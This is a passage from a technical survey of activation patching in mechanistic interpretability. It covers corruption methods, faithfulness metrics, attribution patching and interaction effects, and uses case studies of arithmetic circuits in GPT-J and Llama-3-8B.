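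Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement in 2023. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles. With noise on that token, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after token replacement. The noise had hidden the name and also disrupted the heads that would use the restored signal.

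Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, using 145 pairs of prompts. The peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high when the subject was corrupted with noise as when it was replaced with another subject. Causal tracing uses noise, so the strength of its peak depends partly on the method of corruption. But they do not conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, since token replacement gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

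In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. They also retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which kept 87% of the model's logit difference when averages replaced the other heads. Replacing activations with those from individual prompts gave consistently lower percentages than using averages. Replacing single connections between components instead of whole outputs gave higher percentages. When they replaced connections separately at each token position, the median was well above 100%, even though this version is closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

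The right replacement depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers compiled from written instructions by a program called Tracr, so the algorithm is known in advance. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are "x". A head in this model needs its direct connection to the input only for the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. An activation from another prompt preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeros erase it, so the connection becomes essential. Three search algorithms had appeared to get this circuit wrong because they used activations from other prompts, while the answer key was based on zeros. All three scored perfectly against a key based on the same replacement they used.

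More refined interventions also produce unusual activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations
- rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each one as a combination of a few learned features
- distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space to represent a chosen variable

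All three methods produced activations that differed more from natural activations than natural activations differ from each other. Such methods often still change the model's behaviour as intended, so a successful change in behaviour is not evidence that the activations are realistic.

### Patching along a single direction

Distributed alignment search replaces only part of a vector. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h'$ the one from the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

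$$\tilde h = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This can change the output in the expected way without changing the computation that normally produces it. For example, suppose a network receives a number $x$, either 1 or −1, and outputs the same number. Its three neurons hold $(x, x, 0)$, and the output is $h_1 + 0\,h_2 + 2\,h_3$. The first neuron alone determines the output. The second also contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. The third could affect the output but is always zero.

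Patching from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the activation from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, the same as if the patch had replaced the first neuron, even though that neuron keeps its old value. The patch takes the difference between the runs in the second neuron and adds part of it to the third, which changes the output. Replacing the second and third neurons completely gives (1, −1, 0) and leaves the output at 1.

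GPT-2 small contains a direction much like this in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching the whole MLP activation between indirect-object prompts with opposite name positions raises the logit difference by about 0.4, but patching only along one trained direction lowers it by about 1.3. Training can find a direction with this kind of effect even in an MLP with random weights.

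It is debatable whether this is an illusion, because the patch correctly measures what happens when the activation moves along $v$. The fact that (1, 0, −1) never occurs naturally does not settle the question, since patching the first neuron, which is plainly the right one, gives (−1, 1, 0), and no input produces that either. The two patches differ because the output depends on the first neuron for ordinary inputs and never on the third. The patch along $v$ therefore shows one way to control the network, but not how the network normally works. Comparing it with a patch of the whole component, or checking whether the neurons that carried the effect vary on ordinary prompts, would reveal the difference.

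### Four scores for the same patches

The result depends on the score even when the prompts and the replacement are fixed. The table uses a hypothetical model that can output only three words, "Paris", "Rome" and "the". Each patch is applied to the comparison run, and recovery is the logit difference rescaled to be 0 for the comparison run and 1 for the clean run.

| Run | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Probability of "Paris" | Log probability | Logit difference | Recovery |
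|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 2, 4 | 86.7% | −0.14 | 4 | 1 |
| Comparison | 2, 6, 4 | 1.6% | −4.14 | −4 | 0 |
| Patch raises "Paris" by 2 | 4, 6, 4 | 10.7% | −2.24 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Patch lowers "Paris" by 2 | 0, 6, 4 | 0.2% | −6.13 | −6 | −0.25 |
| Patch raises "the" by 2 | 2, 6, 6 | 0.9% | −4.70 | −4 | 0 |
| Patch raises "Paris" by 10 | 12, 6, 4 | 99.7% | −0.003 | 6 | 1.25 |

The logit difference starts at −4, and raising or lowering the logit for "Paris" by 2 moves the difference by 2 in opposite directions. The log probability of "Paris" also moves by nearly equal amounts. But its probability rises by 9 percentage points when the logit is raised and falls by only 1.4 when the logit is lowered, because it was already close to zero. Raising the logit for "the" leaves the logit difference unchanged but reduces the probability of "Paris" by almost half.

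When Zhang and Nanda scored patches by the probability of the right name, they missed one of the two negative name movers, head 11.10. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in their comparison runs, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference or the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities for all words are from those of the clean run.

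The score also affects where factual recall seems to take place. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subjects in prompts to GPT-2 XL, the total MLP effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens if measured by probability, but 1.22 times if measured by logit difference.

A recovery of 1.25, as in the last row, need not be a mistake. The patched component may push strongly towards "Paris" while components that push against "Paris" in the clean run keep their comparison values. Circuits that omit such opposing components can overshoot for the same reason. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a recovery of 348% for one circuit in Pythia-70m. As the researchers added features to their circuits, recovery moved towards 100%, though not steadily.

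Dividing by a small total effect can also produce extreme values. Suppose one prompt has a total effect of 8 and a circuit recovers 6, while another has a total effect of 0.1 and the circuit recovers 0.5. The recoveries are 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. Adding the effects across prompts before dividing gives 6.5/8.1, or 80%. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing also changes the result for the indirect-object circuit, where recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues had averaged before dividing, which gave the lower figure.

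Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) confirmed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that small denominators cause many of the extreme values. They tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects and found a separate circuit for each prompt. The prompts with the smallest total effects tended to have the largest rescaled errors, even though the gap between circuit and model before rescaling was usually smaller for these prompts than for others. Reporting the undivided effect next to the percentage would therefore keep readers from mistaking many small gaps for large ones.

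### Estimating every patch from gradients

Exact patching needs a new run for every component and position. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $f(m)$ be the score of the comparison run when a component's activation is $m$. The restoration effect is then $f(M(a)) - f(M(a'))$. If $f$ is nearly a straight line between the two activations, its slope at the starting point is enough to estimate the change:

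$$f(M(a)) - f(M(a')) \approx \big(M(a) - M(a')\big)\cdot \nabla f(M(a'))$$

The estimate needs one forward pass on each prompt for the activations and one backward pass through the comparison run for the gradients. One backward pass is enough because backpropagation computes the gradients for every component together. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. The estimate takes about as much compute as four runs, a reduction that Nanda puts at 30,000-fold.

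Nanda found that the estimate was reasonable for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the residual stream. A large change is more likely to reach a region where the slope is different. Suppose the score is $f(m) = m^2$, where the activation $m$ is 0 on the comparison prompt and 3 on the clean prompt. The true effect is 9, but the slope at $m = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching would estimate no effect.

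Several corrections use more than one gradient. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compares some of them, and Wu and colleagues propose another, based on a quantity called conductance. In the example, suppose a researcher moves the input in a straight line from the comparison prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's, and the activation is $3t^2$ after a fraction $t$ of the way.

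| Method | Estimate of the true effect, 9 |
|---|---|
| Gradient from the comparison run | 0 |
| Gradient from the clean run | 18 |
| Average of these two gradients | 9 |
| Average gradient on a straight path between the activations | 9 |
| Average gradient on a straight path between the inputs | 6 |
| Conductance on the same path between the inputs | 9 |

Averaging the two end gradients is exact here only because the function is quadratic. The path between inputs gives 6 because the activation does not change at a constant rate along it. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ of $K$ and $a_k$ the activation there, the two methods that follow this path compute

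$$\text{average gradient: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

The average-gradient method weights the gradient at every step equally, while conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Wu and colleagues prove that when a score is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, and that averaging gradients along the input path can rank them differently.

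Conductances also add up to the total effect across any set of connections that together carry everything to the output. However, a conductance need not match the effect of any patch. Suppose the score is the product of two activations that both rise steadily from 0 to 1. Restoring either one alone leaves the score at 0, and removing either one lowers it from 1 to 0, but each has a conductance of one half.

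Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidate components, which can then be checked with exact patching. Checking the candidates removes false positives, but it does not recover a component that was missed because its gradient-based score was zero.

### How much the results vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the scores change from prompt to prompt. When they computed the exact effects of removing connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for a typical connection. With the basic gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. The effects themselves therefore vary between prompts, and the approximation adds more variation.

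Méloux and colleagues selected circuits from averaged gradient scores and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they resampled the prompts 100 times, allowing repeats, the average overlap across models and tasks was 0.56. It was 0.79 with new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 with paraphrases. The paraphrase figure leaves out the verb-agreement task, so the averages are not strictly comparable. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

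Changing the settings on fixed prompts had even larger effects. For a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must choose a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10, and only three connections were in both. But many of the circuits in this comparison were poor. On the indirect-object task, they had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability may be weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's answers well.

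Changing the noise strength also altered which connections appeared important in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues therefore advise testing a range of strengths instead of reporting one.

Wu and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the wording of the prompts. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, perhaps because they averaged scores over whole datasets before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues selected one for each prompt. Averaging over both groups of templates could rank connections highly even if the model uses them for only some of the sentences.

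## Where a language model computes the answer to an arithmetic question

Arithmetic gives researchers unusual control over the comparison prompt, because they can change the operands, the operator and the result separately. In factual recall, a model can look up the Colosseum's city at the landmark's own position, but to answer "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" it has to combine two numbers. Because of the causal mask, it can do this only at the second number or a later position.

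### Patching pairs of questions in GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for where a model computes the answer to an arithmetic question, mainly in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They wrote six question templates for each of the four basic operations and used numbers from 1 to 300, each of which GPT-J reads as a single token. With two solved examples before each question, the model answered 67.8% correctly. They drew 50 pairs of questions for each template.

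1. Choose two questions that differ only in their operands, such as 11 + 7 and 30 + 12. Call the results $r$ and $r'$, here 18 and 42.
2. Patch one MLP or attention output at one position from the first question's run into the second's.
3. Record how the probabilities of both results change, and repeat for every layer and position.

With $\mathbb{P}$ for the probabilities in the ordinary run on the second question and $\mathbb{P}^*$ for those after the patch, the indirect effect of component $z$ is

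$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{P}^*(r)}{\mathbb{P}(r)} + \frac{\mathbb{P}(r')}{\mathbb{P}^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 18, the first question's answer, from 2% to 10% and lowers that of 42, the second question's answer, from 60% to 30%. The patch restores the first answer by a factor of 5 and reduces the second by a factor of 2. The formula averages these factors to get 3.5, then subtracts 1, so the effect is 2.5.

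This score has no upper limit, and a result that starts with a tiny probability can dominate it. A rise from 0.01% to 1% makes the first ratio 100. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with differences in log probability, and found the same sites:

- the first layer's MLP at the two operands
- attention outputs in layers 11 to 18 at the last token
- MLP outputs around layer 20 at the last token

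When the operator changed but the operands did not, the early effect appeared at the operator's tokens, and the two sites at the last token stayed much the same. The late MLP effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations.

Stolfo and colleagues proposed that early layers encode the operands, attention carries them to the last token, and late MLPs compute the result. But the map of causal effects by layer and token position would look similar if the late MLPs only passed the operands along.

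### Changing the operands but keeping the result

To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that represents only the result, 32, has the same output in both runs, so swapping that output between runs changes nothing. If the component represents the first operand, the swap would put 25 into a run whose second operand is 18, making the sum 43, and the probability of 32 should fall.

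The late MLPs lost most of their effect in this experiment. The early MLPs at the operands still had a large effect, and so did attention at the last token, whose effect peaked at layer 13 in both experiments. Among the MLPs at the last token, those at layers 14 to 18 now had the largest effects. These results fit the proposed division of labour.

However, a component that delivered both operands intact would also have no effect in this control, because the model would add 25 and 7 and still get 32. A single late MLP is unlikely to do this, since attention has already written the run's own operands into the residual stream and the patch leaves them there.

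The score itself also behaves differently when the results are equal. Setting $r' = r$ in the formula gives

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{P}^*(r) - \mathbb{P}(r)\big)^2}{2\,\mathbb{P}(r)\,\mathbb{P}^*(r)}$$

This measure is never negative, so it counts both increases and decreases in probability. It also gives smaller values than the main experiment's measure for changes of the same size. A patch that doubles one result's probability and halves the other's has an effect of 1 in the main experiment, while doubling or halving the shared result's probability gives only 0.25. Some of the drop in the raw effects therefore comes from the formula, so comparing how the effects are distributed among the MLPs is safer.

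### Relative importance and its limits

For this comparison, Stolfo and colleagues defined the relative importance of a set of MLPs, $\mathcal{M}^*$, among all the MLPs they patched, $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathrm{RI}(\mathcal{M}^*) = \frac{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}^*} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \log(\mathrm{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

They applied it to the last token's MLPs in the second half of each network.

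| Operands | Model | Result changes | Result stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| 2 | GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| 2 | LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| 2 | Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| 3 | Pythia 2.8B | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The 40.2% figure is these MLPs' share of the summed, log-scaled effects of individual MLPs, not their share of the change in GPT-J's answer. The formula includes neither the total effect of changing the question nor attention. The logarithm also compresses large effects. If three MLPs had effects of 99, 9 and 0, the strongest would have 92% of the plain sum but only 67% by this measure, because log 100 is twice log 10.

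The drop is still informative, because with two operands the share fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value in every case. The squared formula probably exaggerates the drop, since it shrinks small effects more than large ones. The results for LLaMA and Goat cover only single-digit answers because their tokenizer splits longer numbers into digits.

With three operands, the share fell by only about half. One possible reason is that two such questions can have the same final result but different intermediate results, which late MLPs may also represent. Pythia answered 0.9% of the three-operand questions correctly before fine-tuning and 39.7% afterwards, and the late MLPs had a strong effect only in the fine-tuned model.

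The same MLPs mattered much less when GPT-J did not have to calculate. Their share was 8.7% for questions like "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", whose answer is a number already in the prompt, so producing a number does not by itself explain the arithmetic result. For factual questions the share was 4.2%, and the strongest MLP effects were in early layers at the subject, much as in Meng and colleagues' maps.

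Stolfo and colleagues also patched individual dimensions of the MLP output at layer 19 and listed the 400 with the largest effects for each task. The lists for arithmetic questions with digits and with number words shared half their dimensions. The overlap was 22% to 23% between arithmetic and number retrieval. Between arithmetic and factual questions it was 9% to 10%, about the same as for two random lists.

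### Which transfers a newer model can do without

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much communication between token positions as they could, to find how little of the network is enough to compute the answer. Patching one output at a time cannot show this. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, and developed their reduced model on prompts of the form A + B + C with operands from 0 to 100.

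1. They replaced each token's state after layer 14 with an average over prompts that have the same token there but other operands. The state at "25" can then reflect the number 25 and the fact that the prompt is a sum, but nothing about the other numbers.
2. In all later layers, they stopped every position except the last from attending to other tokens.
3. They let the last position attend to the others in layers 15 and 16 only.

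Every position could still attend to the beginning-of-text token, because blocking this attention ruined the model's performance. Of the prompts the original model answered correctly, the table gives the share the reduced model also got right.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B: full accuracy | Llama-3-8B: share kept | Llama-3.1-8B: full accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
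| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

For A + B + C, the cuts barely reduced accuracy, but averaging one more layer or ending the transfer one layer earlier reduced it sharply. The full model could in principle add A and B at B's position in an early layer and add C later. The reduced model cannot do this but still answers correctly, so this method is unnecessary, although the full model may sometimes use it.

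Two-operand sums fared worse than three-operand ones, and the prompt format seems to be part of the reason. Llama-3-8B kept 85.4% of its correct answers on "A+B=" prompts but all of them on "The sum of A and B is" prompts. Multiplication had the largest losses, apart from one kind of prompt that Llama-3-8B already mostly got wrong.

Very few heads carry out the transfer. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of the reduced model, and its accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5%. Three of the remaining five heads, 16.21, 15.13 and 15.3, attended to the first, second and third operands respectively. When the same 59 heads, or nearly the same set, were removed from the otherwise unmodified model, its accuracy was 98.8%.

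These results support Stolfo's account of attention and locate the transfer more precisely in Llama. In GPT-J the transfer is more spread out. Mamidanna and colleagues had to let the last position attend to the others in eight layers, 9 to 16, which overlap with layers 11 to 18 on the first map. Even then, the reduced GPT-J kept only 64.7% of its correct additions and 44.0% of its correct divisions. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traced the operands in GPT-J to a small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14.

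The early layers still do some work during the waiting period. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping tokens apart, such as copying the original embeddings forward or letting each token attend only to itself and the opening marker. None of these reduced models answered any prompt correctly. Apparently the tokens need general information about the kind of prompt, which the averages preserve.

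This may explain an apparent conflict with *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), which reports that ablating attention in layer 0 of LLaMA 3.2-3B led to wrong answers in 95.7% of cases. Ablating a whole attention layer can remove this general information along with the specific numbers. The two studies also used different models, so the explanation is untested.

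The reduced model almost always fails on short word problems, such as one about how many cookies John and Jane have together, and on short Python programs. It kept 0.5% of Llama-3-8B's correct additions on the word problems and 0.1% on the programs, while the full model answered nearly all of both correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs further components to interpret the language or code in such prompts. Their map, like Stolfo's, describes arithmetic that the prompt states directly.

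### From operands to an answer at the last position

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested the end of the transfer without altering the early layers. Yan had Llama-3-8B add two numbers below 1,000 with a three-digit sum, and copied residual states from one question into another, either at the last position or at all earlier positions. Up to layer 16, replacing the states at the earlier positions produced the other question's answer about 99% of the time, while replacing the state at the last position never did. From layer 17 on, the pattern reversed.

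Yan then zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onward. The model kept at least 99.9% of its correct answers when the zeroing started at layer 18, but almost none when it started at layer 17. Yan numbers the layers from 1 and puts the boundary sometimes at 16 and sometimes at 17, so the result agrees with that of Mamidanna and colleagues to within about a layer.

Once the operands are at the last position, the MLPs do most of the remaining computation, consistent with the first map. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched Llama-3-8B with essentially the same effect formula and found strong effects from the middle and late MLPs at the last position, and from only a few attention heads. When they kept this circuit and replaced all other components with averages, the right answer's logit scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 (everything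 averaged) to 1 (the full model).

A model can fail at arithmetic even when the operands reach the last token. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found this in GPT-2 XL by decoding its intermediate states, and suggests that the model lacks the distinctive MLP and attention behaviour needed to produce the result. The evidence comes from decoding states rather than intervening on them, but it is consistent with the change that Stolfo and colleagues saw when fine-tuning enabled Pythia to handle three operands.

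Kantamneni and Tegmark refined the account of the MLPs in GPT-J by comparing each one's total effect with its direct effect on the logits. In MLPs 14 to 18, most of the effect was indirect, passing through later components, and their outputs increasingly represented the sum. In MLPs 19 to 27, more of the effect was direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones convert it into a score for the correct token.

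This changes what Stolfo's peak at layers 19 and 20 means. The fixed-result control can't distinguish an MLP that computes the sum from one that only converts a finished sum into an answer, since both have the same output when the result is the same. The control located MLPs that represent the result, but the addition may have happened a few layers earlier.

Llama-3-8B also seems to compute an answer several layers before writing it out. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes that could extract the answer only at the last position, starting at layer 16. When Mamidanna and colleagues applied the model's own unembedding step to intermediate states, the answer did not appear reliably until around layer 24. Some of the difference may arise because probes can learn to read a format that the unembedding step cannot.

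Researchers still dispute how the MLPs combine the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number as a position along a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 7 to 25 on the circle with period 10, one starts at 5 and moves 7 steps around to 2, the last digit of 32. They could not isolate the step that combines the operands in this way, and their description of the sum worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B.

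Nikankin and colleagues instead describe simple rules that individual neurons implement. For example, when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, one neuron activates and raises the scores of numbers in that range. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the circuit to answer correctly. The two studies give different accounts of how the model calculates the answer, but both locate the calculation in middle and late MLPs at the last position.

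Other interventions can change one digit of a result without changing the others. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and reports that altering the units group changes only the units digit. Yan edited digits by moving the last position's state along a learned direction, for instance turning 423 into 453. But a direction learned for the tens digit with one hundreds digit mostly failed with a different hundreds digit, unless Yan first rotated it to fit the new context.

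A component can also contain the answer without being needed to produce it. Mamidanna and colleagues could consistently decode the right answer from the outputs of only two heads in Llama-3-8B, 26.3 and 28.18. Yan removed all attention from layer 18 on, including both heads, and the model still added correctly. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues had AI agents explain ten components of the Llama-3-8B circuit, and described some of them as causally redundant. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, that take the sum from preceding MLPs and write it to the logits again.

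## Why separate contributions need not add up to the whole

The 40.2% that Stolfo and colleagues reported for GPT-J's late MLPs is a share of the sum of many separate effects. Such a sum may be larger or smaller than the change in the model's answer that a researcher wants to break down. One cause is double counting, as when a map counts the same information at every layer it passes through. Another is interaction, since a component's contribution often depends on the state of the other components.

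### The identity behind the two patching effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the interaction to the residual stream. A component adds its output, $h$, to a stream that also carries other contributions, $r$, from earlier layers and from other heads in the same layer. They call this route the bypass, because it reaches later layers without going through the component. Let $\Phi(r, h)$ be the model's final score, with a prime marking values from the comparison prompt. Then

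$$\begin{aligned}
\text{restoration effect} &= \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h')\\
\text{pure direct effect} &= \Phi(r, h') - \Phi(r', h')\\
\text{interaction} &= \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r, h') + \Phi(r', h')
\end{aligned}$$

The pure direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while the component keeps its comparison value. Adding all three lines cancels the two mixed runs and leaves $\Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r',h')$, the total effect. Adding only the restoration effect and the interaction leaves $\Phi(r,h) - \Phi(r,h')$, the removal effect. Therefore

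$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \text{restoration effect} + \text{pure direct effect} + \text{interaction}\\
\text{removal effect} &= \text{restoration effect} + \text{interaction}
\end{aligned}$$

Both equations hold for any function $\Phi$, so no experiment could contradict them. Only the size of the interaction is an empirical matter.

Suppose the score is $Y = 2A + B + 3AB$, where $A$ is the component and $B$ is everything else. Each is 0 on the comparison prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. The score is then 0 with neither, 2 with $A$ alone, 1 with $B$ alone and 6 with both. Restoring $A$ in the comparison run raises the score by 2, while removing $A$ from the clean run lowers it by 5. The difference of 3 is the interaction, and the total of 6 is 2 + 1 + 3.

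Those 3 units exist only when $A$ and $B$ are both present, and the formula does not assign them to either one. If $B$ is also a component, restoring it adds 1 and removing it subtracts 4. The two restoration effects then add up to 3, half the total, because neither includes the interaction, while the two removal effects add up to 9 because both include it.

### AND and OR gates

In some circuits, one of the two tests shows no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a circuit in which two components, $A$ and $B$, feed into a third, $C$, and only $C$ connects to the output.

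| Gate | Score | Restoring A or B alone | Removing A or B alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $AB$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | $A + B - AB$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At an AND gate, restoring $A$ alone changes nothing, because $B$ still has its comparison value. A researcher who only restores components one at a time would find $C$ but miss both of its inputs, while one who removes them would find all three. Pearl's patient, who recovers only if he takes both the drug and the aspirin, is an example of an AND gate. At an OR gate, removing $A$ alone changes nothing, because $B$ is enough by itself, so a researcher would find the inputs by restoring components but not by removing them.

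Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" if both words are present. When the comparison prompt consists of random words, removal identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Restoration identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects both words. A component can restore the whole answer just because it lies downstream of the other components the answer depends on.

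The results of these tests can also depend on the order in which a search program runs them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a greedy search that restores one component at a time, drops it from the circuit if the output does not change, and leaves the restored value in place. At an AND gate, restoring $A$ first has no effect, so the program drops it. Restoring $B$ then changes the output because $A$ is still restored, so the program keeps $B$. If it had started with $B$, it would have kept only $A$.

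### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how the rest of the network combines its inputs. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the final score as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to, let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and comparison outputs, and let $\delta_B$ be the same difference for the bypass. Starting from the comparison run, we can move the component a fraction $s$ of the way to its clean value and the bypass a fraction $t$.

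The restoration effect is the change in score as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 with $t = 0$, and the removal effect is the same change with $t = 1$. They can differ only if the slope in $s$ changes as $t$ grows. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add up these changes in slope and obtain

$$\text{interaction} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,\Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\,dt\,ds = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B$$

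Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram that has the four runs at its corners. In the example $2A + B + 3AB$, the mixed second derivative is 3 everywhere, so the interaction is 3. The formula requires a smooth function, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that softmax, the usual normalisation steps and common smooth activation functions meet this condition. They also derive an upper limit:

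$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the score is the sum of a function of $s$ and a function of $t$. A linear network satisfies this condition, and so does a nonlinear function such as $A^2 + B^2$.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report very small interactions in Tracr's compiled transformers and attribute this to the models being piecewise linear, but that property alone cannot explain the result. The function $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ is piecewise linear, yet for inputs of 0 and 1 it is an AND gate, with an interaction of 1. Piecewise linearity guarantees a zero interaction only when all four runs fall on the same linear piece. Still, if interactions are rare in compiled models, benchmarks built on those models will make patching look more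 reliable than it is in trained models.

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean values towards their comparison values. The interaction grew in size roughly in proportion to the distance moved, becoming more negative for name mover head 9.9 and more positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

The formula for the interaction includes both distances as factors. If a researcher chooses more similar prompts, so that both distances halve, the interaction falls to about a quarter, while a single component's effect typically falls only to about half. Effects therefore look nearly additive when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why the direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured nearly added up to the total.

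The explanation is plausible for the attention heads, since the prompts in that experiment differed only in "she" or "he" and the total effect was small. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite replacing a profession with "man" or "woman", the edit Vig and colleagues used for neurons. That edit also changes just one word, yet the neurons' separate effects did not come close to their joint effect, so changing one word can evidently alter the activations a lot.

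The choice of prompts also affects how closely restoration and removal agree in their rankings of attention heads. For verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.989. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the names and about 0.51 in GPT-2 small when that prompt contained three unrelated names. For a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, it was 0.517.

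### More than two parts

When researchers remove several components at once, every pair and every larger group can have an interaction of its own. For a set of components $\mathcal C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

$$\text{joint removal effect of } \mathcal C = \sum_{M \in \mathcal C} \text{removal effect of } M \;+ \sum_{\substack{\mathcal T \subseteq \mathcal C\\ |\mathcal T| \ge 2}} \mathrm{xINT}(\mathcal T)$$

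where $\mathrm{xINT}(\mathcal T)$ is the cross-interaction of the group $\mathcal T$. For a pair, it is the joint removal effect minus the two separate ones. This is also the amount by which either component's removal effect changes once the other has gone.

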